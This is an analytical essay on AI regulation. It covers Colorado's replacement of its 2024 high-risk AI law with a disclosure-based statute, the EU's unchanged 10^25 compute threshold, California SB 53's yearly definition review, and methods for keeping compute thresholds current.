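Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, was the first American law to impose broad duties on companies that build or use "high-risk" AI. It covered decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Companies would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and those using the systems would also have had to run a risk-management program and assess each system's impact every year.

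The law never took effect. After attempts to amend it failed in 2025, the legislature delayed its start to June 30, 2026. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, explain that the replacement drops all three of those duties.

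The new law relies mainly on disclosure. A company must tell people when it uses automated technology that materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the technology's role within 30 days, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). They can also correct wrong data and ask for a person to review the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable.

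These rights help more with individual mistakes than with patterns. If an employer's tool wrongly rejected recent immigrants far more often than other applicants, a yearly impact assessment under the 2024 law should have revealed the gap. Under the new law, each rejected applicant can learn how the tool affected their case but has no easy way to see how it affected others. The state's laws against discrimination still apply, but someone has to discover the pattern before they can use those laws.

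Colorado's new law still classifies uses. It covers the same fields as the old law but a wider range of technology, because a system no longer has to infer anything from its inputs. According to Marmor and colleagues, the law could cover a program that only checks whether an answer falls within an acceptable range.

The replacement also takes more account of other laws. It excludes federally regulated medical devices and treats insurers as compliant if they follow Colorado's existing rules on algorithms. It largely exempts hospitals and other organizations covered by the federal health-privacy law, except when they use AI for employment decisions. In its statement *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the privacy group EPIC objects that the replacement exempts many of the industries most likely to use these tools.

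Compliance costs were a major reason for the change. The Sum & Substance's *Polis immediately signs regulatory-review, artificial-intelligence bills into law* reports that technology leaders and school districts had called the 2024 law too burdensome. The *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025) reports that state agencies also disagreed about which of their systems the law covered. The court system believed the law applied to software that assigns risk scores to people on probation. It asked for the equivalent of seven full-time staff to comply and received funding for half a position.

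Federal pressure was another factor. President Trump criticized the law in a December 2025 executive order. The AI developer xAI sued to overturn the law in April 2026, the Justice Department moved to support the suit, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

The lawsuit probably didn't shape the new text much. A working group that Polis set up in October 2025 released its proposal in mid-March, before xAI sued. The legislature adopted that proposal almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). The suit may still have helped the bill pass easily, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024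 law* (2026).

The 2024 law never took effect, so nobody knows what it would have cost or how much discrimination it would have prevented. The decision to replace it shows that broad preventive duties are hard to sustain politically, but it is weak evidence against use-based rules in general, because the new law is also use-based.

The replacement should cost the state very little. The Colorado Joint Budget Committee's *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2026) put the required funding for 2026–27 at $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time position. The cost is low partly because the state will do little checking, and New York City's experience with bias audits suggests that many violations could go unnoticed. Some classification work remains. Colorado's attorney general may define "materially influence" by rule and must issue rules on the explanations that people receive. The office filed draft rules in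 August 2026.

### The EU's unchanged threshold

Updating a compute threshold should be easier than rewriting a law on uses, since officials need to change only one number. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, which it adopts itself and which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months.

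By July 2025 the Commission was under pressure to revise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned of catastrophic risks, was among the experts who supported revising it and adding a way for developers to rebut the classification. The Act already lets developers argue that their model is less capable than the most advanced ones, so a new process would help only if it were easier to use or accepted more kinds of evidence.

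Industry also lobbied for a higher threshold. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to raise it to 10^26, ideally before the duties began in August 2025. It also asked for an optional alternative based on tested capabilities.

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note from February listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to a change in April, and expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the coming months. Enforcement began in August with the threshold unchanged. Raposo still gave 10^25 as the current threshold in September, and the Commission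 does not appear to have changed it by early December.

Updating the compute threshold is difficult partly because Article 51 doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it. The reasons it gives for an update include better algorithms, which favor a lower threshold, and more efficient hardware, which favors a higher one.

Waiting has also had an accidental benefit. If the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^26 in 2025, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 would have fallen below it, and the Commission would have had to designate them one by one.

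An outdated threshold also creates work for the regulator. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates frontier models has 36 people. Together they have 432 working months a year. If 100 developers asked for exemptions and each request took one person a month, the requests would use almost a quarter of that time. Most of that work would concern models that the Commission had little reason to worry about.

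### California's yearly review

Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and advise the legislature on whether to change them. Its first report is due by January 1, 2027. The department can only make recommendations, so the 10^26 threshold will stay the same unless legislators pass a new law.

An earlier version of the bill went further by letting the state's attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators replaced this power with the yearly advice to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). In Europe, by contrast, the lobbying paper called for officials to use a similar power faster. This may be because everyone expected the EU to raise its threshold, while California's attorney general might have brought more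 companies under the law.

SB 53 also gives the department criteria for a good definition. Developers should be able to learn early and easily whether the law covers them, and outsiders should be able to check. These criteria favor compute and revenue over capability tests, which happen later and require expertise. But the law's stated aim is to cover models "at the frontier", and a fixed compute threshold identifies those models less accurately every year.

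A yearly review can easily miss important news. The department stopped taking public comments on June 1, 2026, six months before Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models were below the threshold. The department could still consider the disclosure in its first report, but other developers and outside researchers would have to wait until the next round to respond formally.

### Four ways to keep a threshold current

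A legislature can fix the number, schedule reviews, tie the threshold to the leading models or let officials change it.

| Method | Predictability for developers | Speed | Exposure to lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | High | Slow, because each change needs a new law | Anyone who benefits from an outdated number only has to block a bill |
| Scheduled review with advice only, as in California | High, with some warning of changes | Slow, though the evidence is ready when legislators want it | Companies can lobby both the reviewers and the legislature |
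| Threshold relative to the leading models | Lower, because it depends on competitors' training runs | Automatic | Low once the formula is in place, but companies supply the figures |
| Power delegated to officials, as in the EU | Moderate | Months if officials act, but they may not | Constant pressure on officials, some of it out of public view |

None of the enacted compute thresholds is relative, though the EU uses a relative standard when it decides whether to exempt a model. If a law set the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run so far, and that run used 10^27 operations, a developer planning a run of 1.5 × 10^26 would be covered. If a competitor then trained a model with 2 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26 and the developer would no longer be covered. Such surprises would only remove duties, because the size of the largest run so far can't fall.

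A regulator could make this more predictable by updating the threshold only once a year. If the compute used in the largest run grows fourfold a year, a threshold that starts at a tenth of that amount will be down to a fortieth just before the next update. That is still much closer to the frontier than the 640th it would reach after three years without an update.

A single unusually large run could also distort the formula. If one company used 10^28 operations while no competitor used more than 10^27, a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would rise to 10^27 and exempt everyone else. Using the fifth-largest run instead would avoid this. Either way, the regulator would need confidential figures from the companies, since outsiders' estimates can be wrong by a factor of three.

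Erben and colleagues propose regular reviews by regulators and expert groups, combined with the Commission's existing power to change the compute threshold. This would address the main weakness of the EU's arrangement, which is that the Commission has no deadline for using that power. Legislators can set one, as they did for a different task in the Omnibus. The amended Article 2 of the AI Act requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts on the overlap with product law by August 2, 2027, while Article 51 still lets the Commission decide when a new compute threshold is necessary.

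A deadline forces officials to decide but doesn't protect them from lobbying. The law could also make a formula the default, so that the threshold would change every January unless officials published reasons for choosing another number. Companies that wanted an exception would have to persuade officials to publicly depart from the formula. But a formula based on the largest training runs would normally raise the threshold, even in a year when better algorithms had made smaller models more dangerous.
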